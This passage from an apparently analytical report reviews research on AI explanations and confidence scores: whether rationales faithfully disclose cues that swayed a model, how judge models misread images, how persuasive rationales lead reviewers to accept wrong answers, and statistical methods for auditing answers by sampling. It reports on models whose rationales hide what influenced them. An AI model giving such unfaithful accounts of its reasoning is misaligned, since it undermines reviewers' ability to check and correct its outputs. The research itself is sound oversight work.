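The bare answer worked better than the full rationale, and the rationale was almost useless without the answer. If a prediction changes along with the rationale, the model may therefore only have copied an answer from it. Copying could also explain part of the large text effect that Liu and colleagues found, because the mistakes GPT-4o inserted always used one of the wrong options. But removing the answer left mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so a detailed description of the photo might have helped more.

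The researchers also copied activations from the end of the model's response into a separate text-only prompt. When the original image contained a cue, the copied activations made the endorsed wrong answer more likely, in 13 cases where the model hadn't mentioned the cue and in 4 where it had. The activations therefore carried information about the wrong answer whether or not the rationale disclosed the cue, but this doesn't show that the model recognised the cue as an influence.

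### When the judge misreads the image

Most of these results depend on a judge model. A judge that takes the image as input can misread it, possibly in the same way as the model being tested. The judges in the two cue studies classified written explanations, so the main risk was that they would misinterpret the text.

For Visual Fidelity, three experts checked 210 verification questions from 100 explanations. They found that 95.2 percent of the questions were properly based on the explanation and the image, and 95.0 percent of GPT-4o's answers were correct. However, an explanation had only about two questions on average, so a single misreading could change its score by half.

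Agreement on whole explanations was lower. After converting the scores to pass or fail, He and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 between GPT-4o and each of two experts, compared with 0.68 between the experts. Part of the difference may be because the experts failed an explanation for one wrong detail, while the automated score passed it if at least half of the details were right.

Replacing the judge also changed the results. On GPT-4o's explanations for A-OKVQA, the gap in average Visual Fidelity between right and wrong answers was 0.085 with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.156 with the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GPT-4o may have repeated some of its visual errors when checking its own explanations. But Qwen also produced a larger gap than GPT-4o when it judged its own explanations, so shared errors can't fully explain the difference.

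Uppaal and colleagues annotated 300 rationales themselves and compared their counts of inaccurate steps with the judge's. The correlation was 0.69 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.45 for LLaVA-NeXT. Asking Claude to justify its labels lowered its correlation slightly, to 0.65. The comparison used only the number of inaccurate steps in each rationale, so a person and a judge could report the same count while flagging different steps.

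Liu and colleagues checked the crops more thoroughly, labelling every V\* Bench case by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's about 90 percent of the time on whether the crops supported the answer. GPT-4o was stricter. It found support for 26.2 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's answers, compared with 37.2 percent for the human labellers. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the three models in the same order. GPT-4o and the human labellers agreed less on questions about how objects relate to each other, such as which one is on the left.

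In the polygon and photo study, two people reviewed 100 responses. The judge matched 54 of their 55 final labels for image cues and all 58 for text cues, although the reviewers initially disagreed on about one in seven image-cue labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4.1's labels. They also had only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of cues.

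A factory that wants a judge model to check bracket rationales should first test it on a few hundred of its own photos, including dark and blurred ones, and count wrong rejections and wrong confirmations separately. If the judge wrongly rejects a reported jagged line, an inspector wastes a minute looking at the bracket, but if it wrongly confirms one, a false rationale goes into the record marked as confirmed by a second model.

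## Whether structured answers help reviewers catch errors

Researchers can test whether the extra fields help reviewers by showing some people only the prediction and others the confidence or rationale as well. The researchers can then count the wrong predictions each group accepts and the right ones it rejects.

### Explanations that let a reader check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In its main example, a model reports that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the model's answer. If the model draws the path, the person can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

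Even in a maze, how much a drawn path helps depends on the question. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out, since another path may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit helps little, because the person still has to measure the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

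The bracket rationale works a little like the drawn path. It gives the location of the dark line, so an inspector with the photo can check for it in seconds, though telling a crack from a smear of oil still takes a dye test. A prediction of "sound" is harder to check because "no cracks visible" gives no location, so the inspector has to search the whole bracket. If missed cracks are the more serious errors, the "sound" predictions most need checking, and the rationale helps least with those.

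Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. They looked for complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either does alone. They judged the explanations verifiable in five experiments, all of which showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also showed it when people saw just the model's answers and confidence scores.

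That split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. They counted written rationales as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logical reasoning. Anyone who already knows the results can easily choose categories that fit them. The argument is still sensible, but the table supports it less strongly than a test with categories fixed in advance would.

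For decisions about individual answers, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's verifiability more important than its faithfulness. For example, an inspector who can examine a bracket can use a rationale that points to a real crack, even if the model based its prediction on a red tag. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or judge how it will behave elsewhere.

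### Reasons that readers can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the opposite situation, in which readers have little chance of verifying the answer. They showed high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

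There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or an explanation with arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | "False trust" |
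|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Since half of the answers were wrong, the share of correct judgments is the average of right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. Rearranged, this gives

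wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 100 − 2 × correct judgments

with everything in percent. For arguments on both sides, that is 67.7 + 100 − 120.8 = 46.9. Full reasoning led to the same share of correct judgments by a different route. It made people accept many more right answers without making them any better at rejecting wrong ones. A factory that worries mainly about cracked brackets getting through would prefer the arguments for and against.

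Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With no explanation, it is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3 percent, the highest of the five conditions. This conflicts with their summary, where they report that reasoning traces and supporting explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation. The supporting explanation led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it increased their acceptance of right answers by more, so false trust fell.

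The study is too small to show which format is best. Each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, or 14 for the difference between two groups. The largest difference in wrong answers accepted is 11 points. Only the increase in right answers accepted, from 60 percent to about 75, exceeds the margin, and only slightly. The margins are probably wider than these figures, because four judgments by the same person aren't independent.

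People rated 83.0 percent of the supporting explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5 percent of R1's reasoning traces. Yet V3 wrote the supporting explanations and had no part in producing the answers. A company that surveyed its reviewers would therefore learn very little about which rationales are faithful. People accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time when they found a reasoning trace helpful, and 35.6 percent of the time when they didn't. But they judged correctly only 55.8 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7 percent when they didn't. A confusing trace seems to have made people warier of the answer.

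### Balanced verifiability

Accuracy can make a rationale look useful when most of the answers are right, because a reviewer who accepts everything will score well. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called balanced verifiability to correct for this. A rater first judges answers without the rationales, which sorts them into four groups according to whether the answer is right and whether the rater judged it correctly. The measure is the average, over the four groups, of the share judged correctly with the rationale:

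balanced verifiability = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Here is an invented example with 100 bracket predictions, 30 of them wrong:

| Prediction | Verdict without the rationale | Cases | Judged correctly with the rationale | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepted | 20 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | rejected | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right | rejected | 10 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Right | accepted | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |

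Balanced verifiability is (0.30 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) / 4, or 0.69. Ordinary accuracy rises from 70 percent without the rationales to 78 percent with them, but the inspector still misses 16 of the 30 wrong predictions. An inspector who accepted every prediction would have an accuracy of 70 percent and a balanced verifiability of 0.50.

However, an inspector who ignores the rationales and repeats every earlier verdict also scores 0.50 on balanced verifiability, even if nearly all of those verdicts were correct. A factory therefore can't use this measure to tell whether its inspectors do better with rationales than without them. It needs the raw counts of errors caught and correct predictions rejected.

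#### People and judge models

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers without a rationale and eight others with one. They judged correctly 83.6 percent of the time without rationales and 80.9 percent with them, a difference of four judgments out of 152. The study therefore found no benefit for people who could already do the mathematics, and no clear harm.

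The accuracy of three judge models rose from 55.0 percent without rationales to 84.8 percent with them. Part of this gain comes from how the researchers chose the problems. They sorted problems into four groups using the judges' own quick verdicts and took equal numbers from each, so the judges were bound to start with an accuracy near 50 percent on this set. The judges reached 85.0 percent without rationales when they could reason briefly before answering, so the rationales seem to have replaced a little reasoning that the judges could have done themselves.

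The judges agreed moderately with the students, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 in the settings that Zhu and colleagues chose for their other experiments. Those experiments used only judge models, so their results may not hold for people.

#### Stronger models

The judges often found it harder to spot errors in the answers of more accurate models. On grade-school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 77.9 percent of the time and had a balanced verifiability of 0.804, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 95.9 percent of the time and had a balanced verifiability of 0.569. The gap was largest for wrong answers that the judges had accepted without the rationale. With the rationale, they caught 59.5 percent of these for Llama but only 7.3 percent for DeepSeek.

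Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models become more persuasive as they improve. That may be true, but stronger models also make different errors. DeepSeek already gets the problems right where a mistake would be obvious, so its remaining errors are probably harder to spot whatever rationale it gives. The pattern also has exceptions. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90.3 percent of the time and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models, at 0.833.

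The paper also reports that training after the initial pre-training stage leaves verifiability flat or worse, but in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions), the finished model scored between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than the pre-trained one. On grade-school problems, both models' scores fell at one stage, when developers trained them on preferences between pairs of answers. For one model, Tulu 3.1 8B, the share of previously missed errors that the judges caught fell from 71.7 to 60.2 percent. Preference training may make wrong answers sound more convincing, but this is a narrower finding than the paper's claim about all training after pre-training.

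#### Rewriting the rationale

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the rationales of three small models without changing the answers. In one approach, they ranked the answers by the model's confidence, measured as average token probability, stated confidence, or the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. They then rewrote the rationales for the least confident answers to express doubt, varying the share rewritten from none to all.

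In most cases, the best result came from hedging either all of the rationales or none of them, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Hedging only some usually didn't do better, because the signals didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to show which rationales to hedge. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from showing a number in a confidence field, because a model that separates right from wrong answers better might do better, and a number isn't the same as a hedged sentence.

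Two methods did help, each on a different kind of question. In mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the rationale to mark the steps where they disagreed. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 in all six combinations of model and dataset, but results on factual questions were mixed. For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the rationale, and the rewritten version carried a visible note beside every claim that Sonnet had marked as wrong or unverifiable. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086, also in all six combinations.

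Both methods gave the reader information that wasn't in the original rationale. The visual fidelity score in He and colleagues' user study did the same for image explanations, since another model had checked the details against the photo. But a reviewer who sees a note from Claude may just be following Claude's judgment. An auditor who can afford to have a stronger model check every claim should also try asking that model for its own answer, which may catch as many errors at a lower cost.

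### Layout and error detection

Structured answers divide text into labelled parts, which might make mistakes easier to find even if the content stays the same. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested this most directly. They took solutions to grade-school word problems, most of them with a deliberate error, and displayed them in four ways:

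- ordinary text
- text that the reader steps through, with coloured values
- lines of simplified program code
- a diagram that connects each value to the calculation that uses it

The last three formats also put a short summary of the problem beside the solution. Each of the 125 undergraduates in the analysis used one format and judged ten solutions.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per solution |
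|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so someone who marked all of them wrong without reading would have scored 90 percent, more than any of the four groups. The accuracy results in the first column could therefore reflect a greater willingness to say "wrong". The error-location results in the second column are better evidence because students had to find the faulty step, and the diagram group scored 19 points higher than the ordinary-text group. The differences in time between pairs of formats weren't significant. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so its significance tests need rechecking.

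The experiment included only one correct solution per student, so it provides very little information about how often students flag correct work as wrong. These false alarms also matter, because they can lead reviewers to discard good answers.

Zhu and colleagues got a different result when they rewrote rationales as numbered steps. This lowered balanced verifiability for all three models on grade-school problems, by 0.017 to 0.047, and had small, mixed effects on competition problems. Shortening the rationales lowered scores on grade-school problems by as much as 0.080. Their raters were judge models, which don't benefit from colours or from seeing one step at a time. Rewriting can also remove or obscure a clue, whereas Zhou and colleagues built every format from the same marked-up solution.

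The benefit in Zhou and colleagues' study came from the display and the summary of the problem, and JSON field names alone provide neither. A developer could store the rationale as separate steps and have the review screen present them clearly, for instance by highlighting the part of the bracket photo that each sentence describes.

### Source text or a model's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task much closer to an audit of structured answers. A model had filled in tables about three news articles on threatened animals, with five fields per article: the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers replaced some values with plausible wrong ones, so that on average 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong.

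One study divided 162 people into three equal groups. The first group could open the full article, the second saw the three paragraphs that a search program matched to the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of the answer without the article.

| Support | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 64.7% | 33.0 |
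| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 25.4 |

The shares of correct judgments don't differ significantly, so someone who read only that column might choose the explanation because it is fastest. The share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from the other figures:

wrong answers accepted = ½ + (answers accepted − correct judgments) / (2 × share of answers that are wrong)

With the explanation, the share of errors people miss is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 60 percent, compared with about 26 percent with the full article and 19 percent with the paragraphs. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 300 errors, people would miss about 179 errors with the explanation, 79 with the article and 58 with the paragraphs. But with the paragraphs they would also reject about 111 of the 700 right answers, compared with 64 with the article and 13 with the explanation.

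People were about equally confident in their judgments in all three groups. Those who saw the explanation had more trust in the model that had filled in the table, but they didn't trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. Most of the damage was on fields that needed a list or a summary, which take more work to check.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations. Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they prompted the model to justify the answer. For some wrong answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. People might have been more careful if they had been told that the model was asked to justify the answer. Still, a rationale field has much the same purpose, which is to justify the answer it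 accompanies.

#### Explanations with the evidence at hand

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people both explanations and sources. Each person saw eight claims, including that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A model labelled each claim true or false and gave a certainty percentage computed from its token probabilities. People could click to read two evidence documents on the same screen, then chose whether to use the prediction or do more research.

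The group that saw an explanation of the verdict relied on wrong predictions 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent for the group that saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty and 35.5 percent for the group that saw only the verdict and percentage restated in words. All three groups relied on correct predictions between 71 and 76 percent of the time. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people relied on the predictions.

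Explanations therefore did little measurable harm when people could read the evidence, whereas in Irons and colleagues' experiment the explanation had replaced the article. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason to keep the source available. The explanations also made people less thorough. Without one, 83 percent of people opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those with one.

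Placing the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to open them. Overall, 64 percent of people opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 percent clicked on links to outside sources. In the factory, the review screen should show the bracket photo beside the rationale instead of behind a link to another system.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to supporting evidence. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly. This may be partly because several participants edited very little in the time available.

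### Displayed confidence and reliance

A confidence number can help a reviewer decide when to rely on the model, though it doesn't give them anything to verify. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 brackets marked 0.95 and on 60 of 100 marked 0.60, and an inspector working alone is right on 75 percent of each group. If the inspector accepts the model's answers for the first group and judges the second independently, they get 170 of 200 right, or 85 percent. The model alone would get 77.5 percent and the inspector alone 75 percent. If the inspector is right on only 55 percent of the brackets marked 0.60, this gain disappears, because accepting the model's answer is better for both groups.

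This may explain why *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Palod and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to people's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. If reviewers can't identify the wrong answers, knowing that 40% are wrong doesn't help them much.

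People respond to a model's stated confidence even when it carries no information about whether the model is right. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used 62.6 percent of the predictions with high certainty and 46.5 percent of those with low certainty, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that right and wrong predictions were equally common at both levels. An overconfident model would likewise lead people to use more of its answers, including the wrong ones.

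Highlighting doubtful words seems to be worse for reviewers than giving one number for the whole answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for single tokens, for relations between parts of an answer, and for the whole output. Marking tokens made people agree with the model more often but didn't make them better at detecting errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, as if the answer had already been checked. A single value for the whole output, the closest of the three to a confidence field, made people less confident in their own final answers.

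*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a randomized experiment by Bo and colleagues with similar results. They gave 400 people logic questions and image-based estimation tasks, and tested a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain tokens, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but none reliably helped people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

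The tone of a rationale can also signal confidence. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in vision-language models' reasoning about moral situations and varied how confident the reasoning sounded. A confident tone made people less likely to detect the errors but did not change how much they relied on the model. People also tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with the outcome. A schema that puts a number in one field and free text in another can therefore give reviewers conflicting signals, such as a confidence of 0.55 beside a rationale worded with complete certainty.

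#### The reviewer's own confidence

Explanations often make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 percent after seeing the answer and 48.8 percent after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose over the three stages. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so most would probably have done better by accepting its answers. Judging by the test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the explanations.

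*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) found something similar with judge models. As the judges received more information, including a written explanation, their average confidence in the answers they got wrong rose from 3.46 to 3.90. However, their confidence tracked accuracy better with the full explanation than without it. An audit that asks reviewers, human or not, to rate their certainty should check those ratings against known answers before using them to choose which cases to review again.

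### No trial varies all three fields

None of these experiments varies the prediction, the confidence number and the rationale together. Warren and colleagues come closest. They varied the type of explanation, the level of certainty and whether the prediction was right, but everyone in their study saw a prediction and a certainty number, so the results can't show what either field adds. It is also unknown whether a good confidence number helps reviewers resist a persuasive rationale, or whether the rationale leads them to ignore the number.

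A factory could test this by dividing its inspectors into five groups. Four groups would get the photo and the prediction. One of these would get nothing else, one would also see the confidence, one the rationale, and one both. The fifth group would get only the photo, to show whether the prediction itself helps. The factory would record how many wrong predictions inspectors accepted, how many right ones they rejected, and how many minutes they spent. It would use a dye test to determine each bracket's true condition.

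Such a trial would have to be large. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted 54 percent of wrong predictions when given no explanation and 47 percent when given two-sided arguments. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of that size, the factory would need about 730 independent judgments of wrong predictions in each group. If a tenth of the predictions are wrong, each group would have to review about 7,300. Researchers get by with fewer reviews by using sets in which 30, 50 or even 90 percent of the answers are wrong, but people who keep finding errors may look harder than inspectors who find an error in one prediction out of ten.

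## Auditing large sets of structured answers by sample

An auditor can estimate how many of 10,000 bracket predictions are wrong by checking a sample. Fixed fields make this easier because a program can group the records by prediction or stated confidence, draw some at random from each group and count the results. If the answers were free text, a person or a second model would first have to find the prediction in each one, and would sometimes get it wrong.

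Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how much the fields help. Their models answered multiple-choice questions in JSON, giving an option letter, a justification of at most 30 words and the probability that the option was right, as a whole number from 1 to 100. Ten models answered up to 8,000 text questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and eight answered 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. The researchers simulated audits by hiding the answer key and revealing the correct answers only for the questions an auditor would have checked. They ran each simulation 5,000 times and recorded how far the accuracy estimates were from the true accuracy. Neither the sampling nor the judge models used the justifications, so the results concern only the prediction and confidence fields.

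### Sampling within confidence groups

Suppose a program divides N answers into groups by stated confidence. Group j has Nⱼ answers, which is a share πⱼ = Nⱼ/N of the whole set, and an unknown accuracy θⱼ. Overall accuracy is the weighted average

θ = Σ πⱼ θⱼ

This is true however the program forms the groups. It knows the shares exactly, because it can count the records. To estimate the accuracies, the auditor draws nⱼ answers at random from each group and checks them. The stratified estimate (statisticians call the groups strata) is

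estimate = Σ πⱼ × (right answers found in group j / nⱼ)

On average, a random sample from a group has the same accuracy as the group, so on average the estimate equals θ. The confidence numbers only determine which group an answer goes into. If a model writes 95 on answers that are right 60 percent of the time, about 60 percent of the sample from that group will be right, and the estimate will use that figure. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 points. Averaging their stated confidence would give an estimate that is too high, but overconfidence doesn't bias the estimate from the samples.

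Here is an invented audit of 10,000 bracket predictions with 200 checks:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Share of the set | Checked | Found right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 7,000 | 0.70 | 67 | 60 |
| 0.60 to 0.89 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 67 | 47 |
| Below 0.60 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 66 | 26 |

The estimated share of right answers is 0.70 × 60/67 + 0.20 × 47/67 + 0.10 × 26/66, or about 81 percent. An auditor who forgot the weights would divide 133 right answers by 200 checks and report 66.5 percent. That figure is too low because a third of the checks went to the smallest group, which had the highest error rate.

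The split of the checks affects how precise the estimate is. Leaving out a small correction for the finite size of the set, its variance is

variance = Σ πⱼ² θⱼ(1 − θⱼ) / nⱼ

Suppose the true accuracies of the three groups are 90, 70 and 40 percent, which makes overall accuracy 81 percent. The typical error, meaning the square root of the variance, is then:

| How the auditor spends 200 checks | High, middle, low | Typical error, in points |
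|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole set | no groups | 2.77 |
| Equally | 67, 67, 66 | 2.86 |
| In proportion to group size | 140, 40, 20 | 2.54 |
| Best possible split | 120, 52, 28 | 2.48 |

The best split, Neyman allocation, gives each group checks in proportion to πⱼ√(θⱼ(1 − θⱼ)). Large groups and groups with accuracy near one half get more checks. An auditor can't calculate this split beforehand, because it depends on the accuracies the audit is meant to estimate. Proportional allocation needs only the group sizes.

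### How many checks confidence saves

GPT-5.5 got 80.54 percent of the text questions right. With 200 human labels, Choi and colleagues found a typical error of 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with the best possible split.

They did not include simple random sampling in this comparison, but its error is easy to calculate:

√(0.8054 × 0.1946 / 200) = 0.028

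That is about 2.8 points. Matching the 2.46 points of proportional allocation would take about 250 random checks, so using the confidence field saved about 50 checks. Equal allocation was much worse than ignoring confidence, since its 200 checks gave about the same precision as 75 random ones.

Equal allocation did so badly because GPT-5.5's answers were spread very unevenly across confidence levels. The researchers started with five confidence ranges and merged any that held fewer than 25 answers. Most answers fell into the highest range, which got the same number of checks as ranges with far fewer answers. In the bracket example, the largest group holds only 70 percent of the answers, so equal allocation does much less harm there.

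Proportional allocation also gives the strongest guarantee that holds whatever the accuracies are. With B checks split in proportion to group size, the chance of missing the true accuracy by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2Bε²)

An auditor would need 738 checks to guarantee an estimate within five points of the true value at least 95 percent of the time. That number is very cautious. With 200 checks, the typical error is 2.46 points, so the estimate would already be within five points about 95 percent of the time.

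An auditor could also check a few answers from each group first and use the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks among the groups. Choi and colleagues describe a design with ten pilot checks per group, and warn that simply pooling the pilot with the later checks can bias the estimate. But for GPT-5.5, even a perfect division would have reduced the error by only 0.05 points, so a pilot would hardly have been worth the effort.

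### Grouping by confidence and allocating by confidence

An auditor could check confident answers less often. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on human preferences between model responses and on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. The scores came from automatic judges, not from the confidence of the model that wrote the answer.

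Grouping by score and sampling in proportion worked well. On the preference data, sampling without groups raised the average squared error by 7 to 62 percent, and it nearly tripled the error for one of the 19 systems. The gains from grouping were often larger than those Choi and colleagues got from stated confidence, probably because some of the judges' scores separated good answers from bad ones better.

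Using the scores to decide how many checks each group got was much riskier. Across the 19 systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5 percent reduction to a 71.7 percent increase. In the worst case, the highest-scoring group had scores close to 1, but people had approved only 77 percent of its answers. The allocation rule treated those answers as almost certain to be approved and cut the group's checks from 25 to 5. When Liu and colleagues made all the scores more extreme, as if the judges were more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations.

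*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* had already proposed in 2024 that people should label more of the items on which a model states low confidence. The paper weights the labels to undo the uneven sampling, which keeps the estimate unbiased in large samples even if the confidence is miscalibrated. But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, as the group with five checks illustrates. An auditor whose model is overconfident can safely use its confidence to form the groups, but should base the number of checks in each group on its size. The auditor should also avoid using too many groups. In one configuration with 100 labels, Liu and colleagues had 40 groups, 30 of which got only two labels each, and the error was higher than with half as many score ranges.

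All of these calculations assume the human check is correct. If inspectors pass a fifth of the wrong bracket predictions and never reject a right one, they will find about 85 percent right when the true figure is 81 percent, and checking more brackets won't remove the difference.

### Correcting an imperfect judge model

A judge model can grade all 10,000 answers, so there is no sampling error from grading too few. It makes mistakes, however, and the share of answers it accepts is usually not the share that are right. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and f its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If θ is the true accuracy, the share of all answers the judge accepts is

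q = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposed using it for judge models, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in s and f.

Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of correct bracket predictions and 40 percent of wrong ones, and accepts 8,455 of the 10,000 overall. The raw acceptance rate of 84.55 percent overstates the predictions' accuracy. The corrected accuracy is (0.8455 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 81 percent.

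People have to check some answers to measure s and f. If they check n₁ right answers and n₀ wrong ones, and the judge grades M answers, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (s − f)²

Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on human labels, and dividing by (s − f)², which is 0.30 here, more than triples all three. With the best split of 200 human labels, 131 on right answers and 69 on wrong ones, the typical error is 3.5 points. Checking 200 random predictions without a judge gives a typical error of 2.8 points.

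Inspectors can't tell which answers are wrong without checking them, so at an error rate of 19 percent, they would have to check about 363 predictions to find those 69 wrong ones. Those 363 checks would be enough to estimate accuracy to within about 2.1 points without the judge.

### Why an accurate judge can waste labels

When most answers are right, a judge can have high accuracy while accepting many of the wrong ones. The judge in this example grades 88 percent of the predictions correctly, but a judge that accepted everything would be correct on 81 percent and provide no information, because its s and f would both be 1. A judge's usefulness for the correction depends on the gap s − f, not on its accuracy.

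Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of answering model and judge. For each pair, they divided the number of human labels needed for a direct random audit by the number needed to measure the judge's error rates, for the same precision. A ratio above 1 means that using the judge saves human labels. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions and for none on the image questions.

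Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84 percent accuracy, but accepting every answer would have been about 81 percent accurate. The ratio was 0.25, so an audit using Sonnet's grades would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 graded the answers of the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B with 89 percent accuracy and a ratio of 1.45, the best of all the pairs. On images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of right answers but also 40.2 percent of wrong ones.

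The ratio is somewhat optimistic even for the six successes, because it leaves out the judge's running costs and the work of finding wrong answers to check, and uses the best split of labels, which an auditor wouldn't know. With running costs included, the best pair saved money if a human label cost more than about 9 cents. For the other five, the break-even price ranged from 34 cents to $21.55. At these prices, several pairs could still save money when experts provide the labels, as long as wrong answers are easy to find. The judges were GPT-5.5 and smaller or older models, and a stronger one might succeed more often.

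### A better use of the same judge

The low count also depends on the formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the correction with prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge to adjust an ordinary random audit. In its tunable form,

estimate = share right among checked answers + λ × (share the judge accepts in the rest of the set − share it accepts among checked answers)

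If the judge accepts a larger share of the checked answers than of the rest, the sample probably contained too many right answers, so the formula lowers the estimate. λ controls the size of this adjustment. At λ = 0, the estimate is based on the human audit alone.

Chen and colleagues' variance formula gives the invented bracket judge a typical error of about 2.2 points with 200 random checks and the best λ, compared with 2.8 for the human checks alone and 3.5 for the correction. The judge would therefore save about a third of the labels. The auditor has to estimate λ from the same checks, however, which reduces precision somewhat. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, even the simple version with λ = 1 has a smaller variance than the correction. The finding that only 6 of 56 pairs saved labels therefore reflects the correction used and is a poor guide to what judge models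 can contribute to an audit.

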